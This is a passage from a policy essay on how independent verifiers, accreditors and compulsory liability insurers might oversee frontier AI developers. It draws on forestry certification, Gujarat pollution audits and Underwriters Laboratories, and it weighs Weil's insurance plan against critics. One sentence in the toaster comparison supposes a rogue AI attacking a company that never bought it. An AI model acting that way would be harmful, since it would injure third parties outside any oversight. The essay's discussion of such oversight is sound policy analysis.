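| Assigned auditors | In Gujarat's randomised experiment, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a polluting plant falsely | Which part of the reform worked, and whether companies would quit a voluntary scheme |
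| Strong accreditation | FSC auditors reported 121% more violations in audits that the accreditor inspected | How much of this came from inspecting the riskiest forests |
| One standard with competing auditors | The strictest FSC auditor still reported almost three times as many violations as the most lenient | Whether auditors who wrote their own rules would differ even more |
| Benchmarking | PEFC failed Britain's timber test and later passed it | Whether forestry improved or only the documents did |
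| Published results | The FSC's public reports made it possible to rank its auditors | Whether publication makes auditors stricter |
| Mandatory insurance | Fire and car insurers paid for honest safety testing | Whether insurers can judge the risks of AI |

Assigning auditors is the option with the best evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. The fees would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its auditor could presumably withdraw. A law requiring audits would remove that problem.

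Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that each leading company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. The low end of that range is 25 times the value of the computing that OpenAI gave METR for its inquiry.

Brundage has raised a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage's institute, AVERI, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from several of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is a sensible compromise for now, because an auditor has to run the models, but a company could withdraw that access after a harsh report.

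Random assignment would also work less well with few verifiers. If there were only three, a developer would soon know all of them, and each verifier would expect to be assigned to the same developer again.

An accreditor has to be able to recognise bad work. An accreditor of AI verifiers could plant known faults in a test model and see which verifiers found them. This would be a version of the back-checks in Gujarat, and it would not require waiting for a disaster. But designing realistic faults would take skilled staff, who are expensive.

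A single standard would stop verifiers from competing to offer easier rules. But it would not make them equally strict, as the FSC shows, and it could go out of date quickly. It could also cover the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change much about how employers behaved, a problem that stricter auditors could not have fixed.

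Benchmarking would let several standards coexist as long as each met a common minimum. A graded score like LEED v5's, unlike GSSI's simple pass, would give verifiers a reason to exceed that minimum. Someone would still have to check whether a verifier's work was as good as its written methods.

Publishing results would help outsiders less in AI than in forestry. Isman used 3,810 reports to compare FSC auditors. Six AI developers with two reports each a year would produce 12 annually, so collecting that many would take more than three centuries. Readers could study each report closely, but they could not use statistics to tell whether favorable results came from a lenient verifier or a careful developer. Publication is still worthwhile because it lets other experts challenge a verifier's reasoning.

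### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil, a law professor, would replace the verifier with an insurer. Every frontier developer would have to carry liability insurance for harm caused by its AI. Competition would reward insurers for assessing risk accurately, because an insurer that was too lenient would charge too little and lose money on claims, while one that was too strict would lose customers to cheaper rivals.

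Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on electrical goods. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want it to be safe. A rogue AI, by contrast, could attack a company that had never bought it.

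In a newer example, American car insurers fund an institute that rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, who have no say in which car the driver buys. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay for these accidents.

Under Weil's proposal, the government would have an easier job than if it licensed verifiers. It would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, while insurers would hire the AI experts. Insurers could revise premiums every year, or sooner if a developer began a large training run or released a model's parameters to the public.

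The plan works badly for rare catastrophes, as Weil admits. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But if the insurer has only $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $1 million a year and its premium would reflect about 1% of the risk.

Weil suggests ways to narrow this gap. Developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. The government could cover losses above a certain level, and courts could impose punitive damages for near misses. Insurers would also have to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones. Weil adds that precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as containing a model during tests, often reduce catastrophic risk too. That is plausible for hacking but less so for biological weapons,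 where insurers would have few small claims to learn from.

Insurers may not want the job. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, said AI was too much of a "black box".

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains why. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how customers govern those models, or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. Cyber insurance, which had similar problems, took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to make them safer.

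Weil's plan would help by making insurance compulsory and giving insurers a reason to demand access. A piece published by LawAI, a legal research institute, gives another reason for optimism. One homeowner has little incentive to protect the neighbours from fire, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. A few insurers that covered all the frontier developers might likewise pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. But the evidence for Weil's plan comes from cases where insurance worked, and cyber insurance, which is a closer comparison to AI than toasters are, gives reason for caution.

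### Can a weak state supervise private verifiers?

Defenders of competing verifiers reply that a government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too easy on its clients. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that licensed private experts are needed because government cannot keep up with AI and industry cannot be trusted to assess itself.

Weil sees a contradiction in the case for private verifiers. It assumes that the government lacks the expertise to regulate AI, but supervising the verifiers requires officials who can overrule expert judgments and resist powerful companies. A government with such officials would have much less need of private verifiers.

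The objection is partly right, but checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer people than doing all of it. ASI inspects only some FSC audits, and its inspections seem to make a difference. The government would still need some excellent technical staff, and it would have to act on their findings even when revoking a licence would embarrass a large company.

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defends private rules more broadly. It argues that critics should compare private standards with actual regulation rather than an ideal regulator, and that competing standards let an industry try several approaches at once and adopt the best. It accepts that industry may capture the process and that standards may race to the bottom, but argues that careful design and government support can contain both problems. The paper mainly defends voluntary standards that many groups negotiate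 together. A verifier with its own private tests and paying clients would have fewer of those safeguards.

In *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that officials who leave AI to private bodies have less reason to understand it or stay in touch with experts. He worries that lawmakers could become complacent and that the government would be even less able to act when it had to.

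Leicht was writing about an earlier version of California's bill, which would have protected developers from lawsuits. Developers would join only if lawsuits seemed a serious and unpredictable threat, so the system gave lawmakers a reason not to fix liability law. The enacted version has no such protection, so that point is much weaker now.

Leicht also objects that private governance mostly acts after the fact. A private body can withdraw a certificate, but it has no legal power to stop a dangerous release. Developers who believe their next model will transform the world may not care much about a lawsuit years later. This objection still applies to California, where no developer has to hire an IVO.

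Moving verification into government would not solve the problem by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for compulsory federal testing before release. Under the plan, the testers could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the testers missed their deadline. The requirement would therefore matter only if the agency had enough people and tools to test every new model on time.

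Experience with forests and fisheries gives mixed support to Leicht's fear that the state will wither. Alaska's fisheries regulators kept their powers through more than two decades of MSC certification. But in Bolivia, private auditors did not make up for the loss of a capable forestry regulator, which fits Leicht's recommendation that governments use private verifiers only while building up their own expertise.
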